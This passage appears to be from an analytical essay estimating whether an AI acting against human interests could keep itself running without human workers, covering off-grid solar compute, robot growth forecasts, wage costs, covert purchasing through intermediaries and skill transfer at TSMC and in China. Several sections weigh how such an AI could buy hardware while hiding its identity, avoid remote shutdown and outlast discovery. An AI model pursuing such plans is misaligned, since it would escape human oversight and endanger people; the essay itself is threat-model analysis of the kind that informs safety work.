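Solar panels and batteries would eliminate the fuel deliveries and most of the balancing. A site with 1,000 GPUs that draws 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the servers and the cooling, needs 1.5 megawatts around the clock. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about a quarter of their rated output, so the site needs about 6 megawatts of panels. It also needs 24 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through sixteen hours without useful sun. In a cloudy week, the AI could run more slowly. A few people could keep the site running by cleaning panels and replacing fans, pumps and inverters.

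The panels might last 25 or 30 years. The batteries and inverters would probably need replacing after 10 to 15, so they could fail before the chips did.

An isolated site is hard to scale up. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt data center would need 4 gigawatts of panels and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Building all this would take a large construction workforce and the output of many factories. An AI can run far more hardware on the grid, but it then depends on thousands of people whom it doesn't choose. Once an isolated site is running, it needs few people, though it supports a much smaller AI population.

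Old chips make the trade worse because they need more electricity for the same work. Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters and got 1,512 tokens (pieces of text) per second from 128 older V100s, compared with 37,045 from eight newer B200s. The V100s' carbon emissions per token were about 41 times as high, mainly because of the electricity they used.

### Could an AI live off salvage?

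Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might not need anyone's help to survive. In an online debate, he asked what would happen if everyone on Earth died and left one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Whenever the robots found another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself. The robots could also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. He argued that solar cells work for 30 years and GPUs reportedly for decades, especially if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. He also said that there are decent GPUs in ordinary houses and vast numbers in data centers. Student-built robots costing $20,000 can already vacuum and cook a meal, though clumsily.

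Byrnes accepted that this growing population would need a long time to learn to make chips, but he expected it to have that time and to need a much simpler industry than today's. For example, it could write circuit patterns with electron beams. That method is far too slow for commercial production, but the machines are much easier to build than ASML's, and an AI could fill enormous warehouses with them.

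Byrnes's main critic replied that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it, and that the grid would collapse within days. He thought an AI that destroyed civilization before automating it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, because it would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone. He gave no calculation for this range. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic said he had missed that, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

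Byrnes has the stronger argument about power, and the failure records support him on how long chips last, at least for the first decade. His assumptions about intelligence and robot dexterity are weaker. He assumes that one chip is enough for a human-level mind, but Cao and colleagues used at least sixteen V100s for a 70-billion-parameter model far less capable than von Neumann. He also needs robots that can take apart a server, wire up a panel and fix another robot's arm, which is much harder than vacuuming.

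The scenario is also a poor substitute for hiring people, because it begins with everyone dead and nobody guarding the data centers. An AI that still has living opponents can't send two slow robots to collect their GPUs, and if it killed the opponents first, it would be betting its survival on repair skills it had never tested. Salvage makes that gamble less hopeless than AI Impacts suggested, but the AI would still need workers before taking it.

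### How fast robots could multiply

An AI would still need some people until it had enough robots to replace them all. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast machines could build more machines, estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. That growth would begin only once AI could control a robot as well as a person controls their own body. Forethought expects that before then, AIs will direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold.

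Forethought reached the one-year figure in two ways:

- It compared what factories produce with what they contain. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently a slip.) If all that output were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought then assumed that highly capable AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four.
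- It worked out how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthened this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories and rushed construction is expensive. It then came back down to about a year, since AI would also do the office work that is part of a robot's price.

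Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The last time the world's robot population doubled, it took six years. The first calculation also covers only manufacturing, but robots need power stations and mines too.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses that last problem. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, combined 2017 American input-output tables for 402 industries with tables of each industry's equipment and buildings. Together, these show how much of each industry's output would be needed to expand all the industries at once. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction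 delays. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Binder argues that growth could be this fast because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and have little use for factories they can't staff. If factories could also make the workers, it would make sense to invest far more of the output in building more factories.

But the economy wouldn't begin fully automated. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two the second, and robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work, and doesn't think current systems are close to that. A one-year doubling time is therefore weak evidence of when the last human worker would become unnecessary.

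### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never arrive.

They disagreed first about the robots' bodies. Lee thought current humanoids were nowhere near good enough. He said dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. No robot hand matches the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. Cotra suspected that the robots' brains were the bigger problem. If so, better AI could suddenly make the bodies already in production useful. She wanted to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, since the answer would show whether nobody knows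 how to make one or nobody has found it profitable.

Lee worried even more about repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth having, however clever it is, if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. He granted that an AI needing only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them. That becomes hard to sustain when an AI needs millions, because the repairs themselves take labor.

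Lee expected manufacturers to need 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot that can do everything a person can to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. He based this partly on delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, he had tried Starship's sidewalk robots, which worked well, and had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra thought that once good robots existed and production was doubling every year, people should extrapolate the trend as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow a fairly predictable curve, but he didn't think anyone could predict when robots would become reliable enough. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, which had spent years getting from handling 99 percent of situations to handling 99.99 percent.

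Cotra's forecast also relies on AI that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the chip industry if all its employees vanished but left the machines and textbooks, and thought it could take decades. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AIs on much of that tacit knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thought AI might find a faster route that skips ordinary robots, such as tiny biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought such technology might take decades to develop.

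Lee's reasons seem stronger for the last few percent of jobs, where a robot has to be reliable in places nobody designed for it. They are less convincing for the 50-year figure, because he argued mostly from robots with far less capable AI than Cotra expects. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread quickly, even if their hands were still poor.

### Robots at work now

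Burleigh reports Goldman Sachs figures in which the humanoid market grows from 20,000 robots in 2025 to 1.4 million in 2035, doubling about every 20 months. If these are annual sales and growth is steady, manufacturers will have built about 4 million humanoids by the end of 2035, compared with Lee's lower figure of 100 million for replacing people.

Power companies have begun using robots, most visibly in China. State Grid, the country's largest grid operator, plans to spend about $1 billion on roughly 8,500 AI-powered robots to inspect and maintain the grid, or about $118,000 per robot if the money covers nothing else. Humanoid robots have taken over some inspection rounds at a power facility in Guangzhou, and in 2022 a robot repaired power lines in Wuhan. Inspection is the easier part of the job. A robot can read gauges and photograph insulators, but a person may still have to replace a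 damaged insulator.

Machines already carry most of the wafers in chip plants. Lee assumed that owners had automated most of the routine work and kept people on because machines sometimes need fixing. Cotra expected the chip shortage to push companies to automate more of the work, since they want to build new plants faster than they can train staff. Inspection robots and wafer conveyors are weak evidence of when a robot will be able to take apart a vacuum pump. Robots doing that sort of repair at many sites would be much better evidence for Cotra's timeline than the number of humanoids sold.

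### Thirteen halvings

The previous estimates put today's workforce somewhere between a few million people and tens of millions. Suppose an AI needs 10 million people now and wants to get by with 1,000, a number it could select one by one. The number of times it has to halve the requirement is

log2(10,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3

At one halving a year this takes about 13 years, and at two a year it takes under seven. The rate matters much more than the starting point. Starting with 50 million people would add only 2.3 halvings. But at one halving every six years, the pace of the last robot doubling, the process would take 80 years. For comparison, if output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, a respectable rate for a rich country, the labor needed for a given output halves in about 35 years.

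If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of people the AI needs falls slowly at first and then quickly, rather than halving each year. Suppose the AI starts with 20,000 robots, each able to replace one of the 10 million workers. After five years it has 640,000 robots and still needs 94 percent of its people. It needs about half of them after eight years and none by the end of the ninth. The need ends sooner than it would if the workforce halved every year, but the AI has to employ most of its people until shortly before the end. It would need about 75 million worker-years of labor in total, compared with about 14 million under yearly halving.

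Growth can also cancel out the labor saved by automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, an economy could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers than at the start. An AI could therefore automate 95 percent of the work and still employ as many people as before if it ran 20 times as much hardware. To get down to a small workforce, it would have to put off some of that growth or automate the remaining tasks as well.

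How far the number of workers must fall before the AI stops needing them depends on how much lost production it could withstand. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines in an industry could keep producing something, however little, if all the people left. At present, any major industry would stop completely without its people. An AI whose whole supply chain had reached adequacy could survive a walkout, but its output would fall catastrophically, so it might go on employing millions of people for years after it could technically do without them.

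Hiring is enough only if the AI can keep its workforce for as long as it needs one. If Cotra is right that it would need people for ten years, existing chips might last long enough, since 39 percent would still be running at a loss of 9 percent a year. If Lee is right that it would need them for fifty years, fewer than 1 percent of the chips would be left at that rate, and about 19 percent at a loss of 3.3 percent a year. The AI would therefore have to keep chip plants staffed through more than one generation of workers.

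A skeleton crew would be enough only while companies kept building robots for their own reasons. If a conflict or a collapse stopped them, the AI would also have to employ the robot builders and their suppliers for all those years.

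## Could an AI buy chips and power as an ordinary customer?

In a stronger version of the hired-labor argument, the AI hires almost no one itself. TSMC already employs chip technicians, and power companies employ line crews. An AI with money could rent servers, pay for the electricity, and leave the recruiting, training and supervision to the firms that do it now.

AI companies themselves buy computing this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. In 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the American form that a company files before selling shares to the public. Its suppliers own the data centers and GPUs that Claude runs on, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee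 over twelve months, which implies a little over 5,000 employees, none of whom has to run a chip plant.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). At the $100,000 to $200,000 of value added per worker used earlier for the four big firms, that money paid for about 45,000 to 90,000 worker-years of labor outside the company, or fewer if much of it went to suppliers' profits.

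### What a customer can't order

The British economist Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. Firms aren't always necessary: in the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and a place to work, and get looms and yarn on credit. But using a market has costs, because a buyer must find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay.

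Coase thought this arrangement was most useful when buyers couldn't say in advance exactly what they would want done. That happens more often with labor than with goods, since a buyer of goods can usually settle the main points beforehand.

Computing is easy to buy because the customer can specify the type of chip, the number of hours and the price, and the supplier arranges repairs such as replacing a cooling pump. Buying it therefore removes most of the need to hire and manage people. The AI doesn't need to know how to judge a technician's work, because the technician's manager does that. It also doesn't have to support the whole minimum workforce, as long as other customers pay for the rest of the mine and the rest of the grid.

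In exchange, the AI gives up the power to direct the work. An AI preparing to survive a conflict would want TSMC to keep a plant open after its other customers have gone, and a utility to supply its data center first in a blackout. A customer can't order either unless the supplier has agreed to it.

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's warnings that it depends on TSMC for chips and that the big cloud providers could favor their own AI models when allocating computing capacity. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they have a financial reason to keep supplying it. They would have much less reason to supply an AI they knew was acting against human interests.

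A supplier can refuse to sell to an AI only if it knows the customer is one, though. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. On $33 billion of revenue in nine months, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Online access to software is much easier to get under false pretenses than a grid connection, but the estimate suggests that an AI could buy some things even if nobody would knowingly sell to it.

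### The wage bill

If the AI couldn't buy chips and power, it would have to pay the workers itself. Suppose each one earns $100,000 a year, which is close to the $103,600 that Burleigh gives for American power-plant operators but well above the $58,810 that the median American energy worker earns.

The table compares the resulting wage bills with the revenues of the two best-known AI companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports unaudited revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, cites unnamed people who put the annualized revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at an unconfirmed $50 billion at the end of November.

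| Workers | Wages per year | Compared with Anthropic's revenue | Compared with OpenAI's revenue (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | 15% | 20% |
| 10 million | $1 trillion | 15 times | 20 times |

The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable. The difference hardly matters here, because a thousand workers would cost Anthropic about half a day's revenue and ten million would cost more than eight times the two companies' combined revenue. Even at $20,000 each, ten million workers would cost $200 billion a year. None of these sums includes materials, machines or buildings.

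So money is a serious obstacle for an AI that has to employ the whole industrial base, but not much of one for an AI that only needs a skeleton crew.

### A company's revenue is not its AI's money

The comparison with revenue overstates what the AI could spend, since these companies have already spent most of the money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter when it took in $17 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report, also from an unnamed source, that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations on about $10 billion of revenue. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of that quarter. That would pay 100,000 workers for 13 years, or 10 million for about seven weeks. The company has also committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

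People decide how to spend this money, and Claude has no shares and no seat on the board. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. The founders hold a special share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

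An AI inside such a company might not need to control the money to get chips, because the company is already buying them for it. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. An AI that wanted more hardware might get it by continuing to be useful. But it couldn't count on that hardware, because the company would still decide what ran on it and could replace the model with another.

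An AI that earned its own money would avoid that problem, but it would have to start small. It could plausibly earn enough for a thousand salaries, since many medium-sized businesses do. To pay 100,000 people, it would have to build a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue while competing with AI companies that sell much the same services. Anthropic had $41 million in revenue in 2023 and $33 billion in nine months of 2026, so very fast growth is possible, but it had outside investors and could sell openly under its own name.

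### Who signs the contract

An AI has no legal capacity to own property or make contracts in its own name. The law treats it as a product or somebody's property. To rent a building or order a transformer, it would need a person or company to act as the customer.

A company can own things, borrow and employ people, and an AI might in practice make all its decisions. But people have to register the company, open its bank account, and answer to tax authorities and courts. They also have the legal rights over what the company buys. If they kept the money or sold the servers, the AI couldn't sue them. The AI wouldn't have to manage thousands of technicians, but it would still have to trust a few people with nearly everything it had.

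Banks can freeze accounts, and courts can order them to. Cryptocurrency might let an AI hold money without a bank, but a utility planning a new substation would still want a customer with a legal name and a credit record. Sellers of AI hardware and computing are asking for very large spending commitments, so they will also want to know who the buyer is. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion by mid-November 2026, with about half due by the end of 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that about 80 percent of Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancelable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity.

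### Chips, grid connections and electricians

Even rich and respectable customers have to wait for computing. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, and it links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It can get some capacity sooner by paying more. Rijo reports that it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than the same computing under its multi-year contracts. An AI could also pay more to get computing sooner, but it would be bidding against companies with tens of billions of dollars to spend.

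Grid connections are harder to speed up with money, because the seller often needs a regulator's permission. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that Oracle cited force majeure (events beyond its control) after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks complicated its efforts to secure power for a planned data-center campus in New Mexico, which was to provide computing for OpenAI. Some American states have pushed for moratoriums on new data centers. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centers need, so unwillingness to pay isn't the reason it is waiting.

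The isolated solar site described earlier wouldn't need a connection, but electricians would still have to wire it, and they are scarce too. Goldman Sachs estimates that the American power industry will need about 500,000 more workers by 2030, and Burleigh quotes the bank's warning that "training cannot happen at the pace capital is being committed". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO expects AI to create more jobs for construction workers* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that pay had "nearly doubled" for people building chip plants and AI data centers, and that there was still a great shortage. His figure needs some caution because he sells the chips that go into these buildings and has an interest in describing a boom, but Goldman's estimate also suggests a shortage.

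When training takes three or four years, higher pay mostly moves existing workers around at first. Suppose a region has 100,000 trained technicians earning $100,000 each, and a 5 percent raise brings in only 1 percent more, mainly from retirement and neighboring trades. To get 10,000 more technicians this year, employers would have to raise pay by 50 percent. Their total wage bill would go from $10 billion to $16.5 billion, so each additional technician would cost them $650,000 as a group, because everybody gets the raise. (These numbers are invented, but the effect is general.)

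A single employer can do better by outbidding the others. If an AI wanted 1,000 of those technicians, it could offer double pay and spend $200 million a year, which companies the size of those above could afford. If it wanted 50,000, many would have to leave the utilities and chip plants it buys from, which would undermine its own suppliers.

### Before and after discovery

An AI with money and a few intermediaries could buy a lot as long as nobody knew it was an AI. Goods it owned outright would be worth more to it than services, because a cloud provider can switch off a rented server remotely. If GPUs cost $50,000 each including a share of the server, solar panels $1 per watt, and batteries $300 per kilowatt-hour, the equipment for the site with 1,000 GPUs, 6 megawatts of panels and 24 megawatt-hours of batteries would cost about $63 million. That is less than a year's wages for 1,000 people.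 At the same prices, a one-gigawatt version would cost about $42 billion and need more than 650,000 GPUs. Deliveries would take years and come from a few suppliers, any of which might ask who the buyer was.

Discovery would affect undelivered orders first. An AI that ordered chips 18 months ahead would have to stay undiscovered for all 18 months, because the seller could cancel the order the day it found out. The intermediaries might also have their accounts frozen. What the AI had already received would keep working for a time unless the authorities found and seized it, and the failure records suggest that a stock of chips could last for years. But the AI couldn't stockpile grid crews for next winter or a working chip plant for ten years from now, so it would still need suppliers to keep supplying it.

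An AI that had openly taken control of a government could instead pay the workers through taxes, for as long as people paid them and accepted the currency. A trillion dollars in wages is under 1 percent of the world's annual output of $118 trillion. By then, the AI's bank balance would matter much less than whether the people in the power stations and chip plants still did what it asked.

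## Can AI instructions and high pay replace experienced workers?

An employer can buy skilled work only from people who already have the skill. Few experienced grid technicians or chip engineers are out of work, so an AI that had to staff these industries itself would have to either hire beginners and tell them what to do or pay experienced people enough to leave their employers. Nobody has run a chip plant with beginners following instructions through earpieces, but a Taiwanese company has moved chipmaking skill to Arizona, and the Chinese government has tried to buy Dutch expertise.

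### How AI-directed labor would work

AI-directed labor is physical work done by people following an AI's instructions in real time. Suppose a cooling pump at a data center starts to leak, and the only mechanic on duty has never repaired one.

1. The mechanic puts on a camera, a microphone and an earpiece. The AI also gets pressure and temperature readings from the building's own instruments.
2. The AI recognizes the model of pump, looks up its manual and repair history, and works out the likely fault.
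3. It gives one instruction at a time, such as closing a particular valve, and checks through the camera that the mechanic has closed the right one.
4. When the camera isn't enough, it asks questions. Is the housing hot? Does the bolt turn freely? It changes the plan if the answers are unexpected.
5. Meanwhile it has an electrician cut the pump's power, sends someone to the storeroom for a new seal, and moves computing work to servers that other pumps cool.

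Forethought suggests that with enough recordings, an AI could also find improvements for whole factories and industries. None of this requires better robots, so it could in principle spread quickly, although regulation and people's limited ability to adapt might slow it down.

An AI can tell a mechanic which bolt to loosen, but it can't supply the skill that comes from practice. An experienced mechanic feels a thread starting to strip and stops, while a beginner may have to strip one to learn what it feels like. A camera shows the AI very little of this. Instructions should therefore help most when the worker lacks information and a mistake is easy to undo.

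### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold is the product of three numbers:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker |
| Better-run organizations | about 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
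| More manual workers | about 2x | Forethought's guess about how many office workers would switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The first number comes from studies of how much output varies between workers in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, about the best of 740 workers, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study puts that worker's output at 1.9 times the average. Forethought rounds up to 2 because an AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

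For organizations, Forethought used three papers on differences between firms to estimate that a firm that improved by two standard deviations would produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much. It chose two standard deviations, rather than the three it had used for workers, because good firms also have better equipment, which an AI couldn't quickly provide. Forethought cites no study for the last number. One reader doubted it, pointing out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many office workers would rather live on less than take a manual job.

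David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, objected to assuming a normal distribution, in which almost nobody is several times better than average. If the real distribution has a fat tail, a few workers are many times better, and bringing everyone up to their level would gain far more than a factor of two. He added that most productivity studies measure work in which nobody could be that much better. A worker on an assembly line, for instance, can't go faster than the line. Benjamin Todd, who has written about differences in productivity, replied that the studies he had seen usually found normally distributed output, except in relatively elite office work. He agreed that they might miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale. Forethought's appendix cites a study with a much wider spread, in which workers three standard deviations up were 25 times as productive as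 the median.

A wide spread in workers' productivity doesn't necessarily help the AI, though Manheim may well be right that it exists. Suppose the best repairer in a plant is worth ten average ones because she finds faults nobody else can. An AI with her knowledge could make her colleagues much better. If the AI lacks that knowledge, losing her hurts the plant as much as losing ten average repairers.

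Part of the tenfold increase in output comes from doubling the number of manual workers, so output per worker rises only sixfold. A workforce of 10 million would therefore shrink to about 1.7 million, not 1 million. That is 2.6 of the 13 halvings needed to reach a thousand people. Chipmaking would probably gain less than other industries, because TSMC and ASML are already top firms. Construction and mining have more to gain, because some firms in those industries are much better run than others.

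The whole estimate assumes willing workers who follow the advice they get, as does Lee's idea of a society run through earpieces.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) offers some experimental evidence on whether AI help can stand in for practice. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory work with either AI help or only the internet. Earlier studies of this kind were pilots with at most ten people or covered only short tasks. AI models were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which gave reason to expect that they would help novices a good deal.

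In the group with AI help, 5.2 percent finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, four of 77 people finished with AI help and five of 76 without it. With so few finishers, the difference could easily be chance. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI help nearly doubling the completion rate or lowering it considerably. But about 94 percent of the novices across both groups failed to finish, so AI help at that level didn't turn beginners into competent technicians.

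The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. It tested whether novices could get useful help from an AI and apply it, but not whether they would do better with an AI that watches every movement and interrupts before a mistake. A modest improvement in the instructions could also greatly increase the share of beginners who finish a long job. In a hypothetical job with ten steps, if beginners get each step right 75 percent of the time, only 6 percent of them will finish. If they get each step right 90 percent of the time, 35 percent will.

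Laboratory work is also only a rough proxy for repairing pumps or chipmaking tools. A more relevant trial would give beginners cameras and earpieces, have them repair such equipment, and compare them with technicians who had finished an apprenticeship.

### Lee's vanished workers and Cotra's two answers

Lee was thinking of workers' detailed knowledge of their own jobs when he guessed that restarting the chip industry without them could take decades. In his conversation with Cotra, he described plants in Taiwan where thousands of people each look after something very specific and know, for example, that a certain machine needs certain settings to prevent a certain problem.

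Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AIs on such work through reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and its developers reward the ones that work. Cotra also said that a general enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Lee's example makes the first answer look fairly plausible. A machine setting is a number, so an AI connected to the machine could record it, along with what happened to the wafers afterwards, even if the technician may never have written it down. An AI could also see more faults than any one person. A fault that occurs once in ten years on a given machine would occur about 100 times a year across 1,000 such machines. The feel of a bolt that is too tight is harder to record, and companies have little reason to pay for such recordings at every small supplier. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, raised this problem. Cotra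 guessed that general-purpose robots would do the remaining work, having learned many physical tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

Trial and error is also limited by how long each trial takes. The mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines take months to make. If each attempt took three months and the AI needed ten attempts, each building on the last, that one part would take two and a half years. A smarter AI might need only four attempts, or run several at once, but it couldn't find out whether a mirror works before somebody has made it.

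Both answers also require time with the experts or the equipment before anything goes wrong. An AI that had watched chip technicians for five years would be far better prepared than one that started learning on the day they left.

### TSMC's plant in Arizona

TSMC's move to Arizona is a test, under favorable conditions, of whether chipmaking skill can be transferred to a new place. The company was copying its own process, could send its own staff to teach it, and had plenty of money. It announced a $12 billion project in 2020, and its planned investment had grown to $265 billion by 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The American government awarded it up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

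TSMC began building its Arizona plant in April 2021. In July 2023, the company's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that too few workers knew how to install the equipment, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. Fortune (2023) reported that production would probably slip from late 2024 to 2025 and that TSMC might fly in technicians to train the local workers. Quartz cited a Nikkei Asia report of a task force of more than 500 experienced people. The total sent from Taiwan eventually passed 1,000.

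The plant then did better than Liu had warned. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) says mass production started in the last quarter of 2024, three and a half years after construction began and about when TSMC had first hoped. The site made $514 million in profit in 2025. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that the Arizona plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was no worse than at the flagship plant in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. That is the company's own claim, but the profit makes it easier to believe.

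So a company with willing experts can move chipmaking to another continent in a few years, which is evidence against a wait of decades, at least while the experts are available. But TSMC used experienced workers, not beginners following instructions. Its Arizona plant relied mainly on engineers from Taiwan when production began, according to World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈*. Arizona already had chip workers, at Intel and elsewhere, but their experience was mostly with older kinds of chip.

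Local apprentices who look after the plant's pipes, wiring and chemical lines train for 12 to 18 months. Those who maintain the chipmaking tools or run the process train for 18 to 24 months, on full pay. Technicians earn about $30 an hour, so two years of training costs up to $125,000 per person in wages. TSMC has also tried shorter courses for equipment technicians, which Arizona State University offers and which last 5 to 18 weeks. Three groups of the university's trainees were working on TSMC's production lines by late November 2026, according to UDN's *台積電攜手亞利桑那州立大學培訓設備技術員 三批學員已上線*. If graduates of the short courses do as well as the apprentices, that would suggest beginners can learn much of the job quickly while experienced colleagues are nearby.

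TSMC's second Arizona plant is going faster than its first, which took up to three years to build. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that TSMC has since cut the time it takes to build a plant abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Mass production at the second plant should start in the second half of 2027, a year earlier than TSMC first forecast. TSMC now has local staff, suppliers and project managers who have done this before. An AI building its own plants would presumably get faster too, but only after completing its first.

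TSMC's Arizona operations still depend on Taiwan. Huang said TSMC would always start its newest processes in Taiwan and transfer them abroad later. The company is also still short of labor, has had trouble getting visas for overseas staff, and hopes its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment will follow it to America.

### China's attempt to build ASML's machine

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. The Chinese government has therefore tried to build its own, partly by hiring people who know how ASML builds them.

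China's prototype was ready in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made any working chips. Former ASML engineers led the work. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and copying components from older machines, and the wider effort, which the electronics company Huawei helps coordinate, involved thousands of engineers. Signing bonuses for semiconductor experts from abroad started at between $420,000 and $700,000, and came with help to buy a home. Reuters gives no total cost. The government's semiconductor program had been running for six years by then, and the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

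High pay helped the project recruit ASML veterans, including the company's former head of light-source technology. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The prototype produced light but couldn't yet print chips. It lagged mainly in its optics, and the project lacked the optical systems that ASML gets from Carl Zeiss, a German company. This fits the idea that knowledge about such a machine is spread across several companies, so hiring experts from one of them provides only part of it.

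In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that even a complete machine would not be enough for Chinese engineers to reproduce ASML's technology. The engineers could learn about the machine's parts and some design choices, but they would not learn everything ASML learned from years of failed attempts, or how to maintain the machine at a competitive speed. They would also lack ASML's relationships with its suppliers. An AI that took over a plant would have the advantage of working machines, but it would have the same trouble with maintenance and spare parts if ASML's staff stopped helping.

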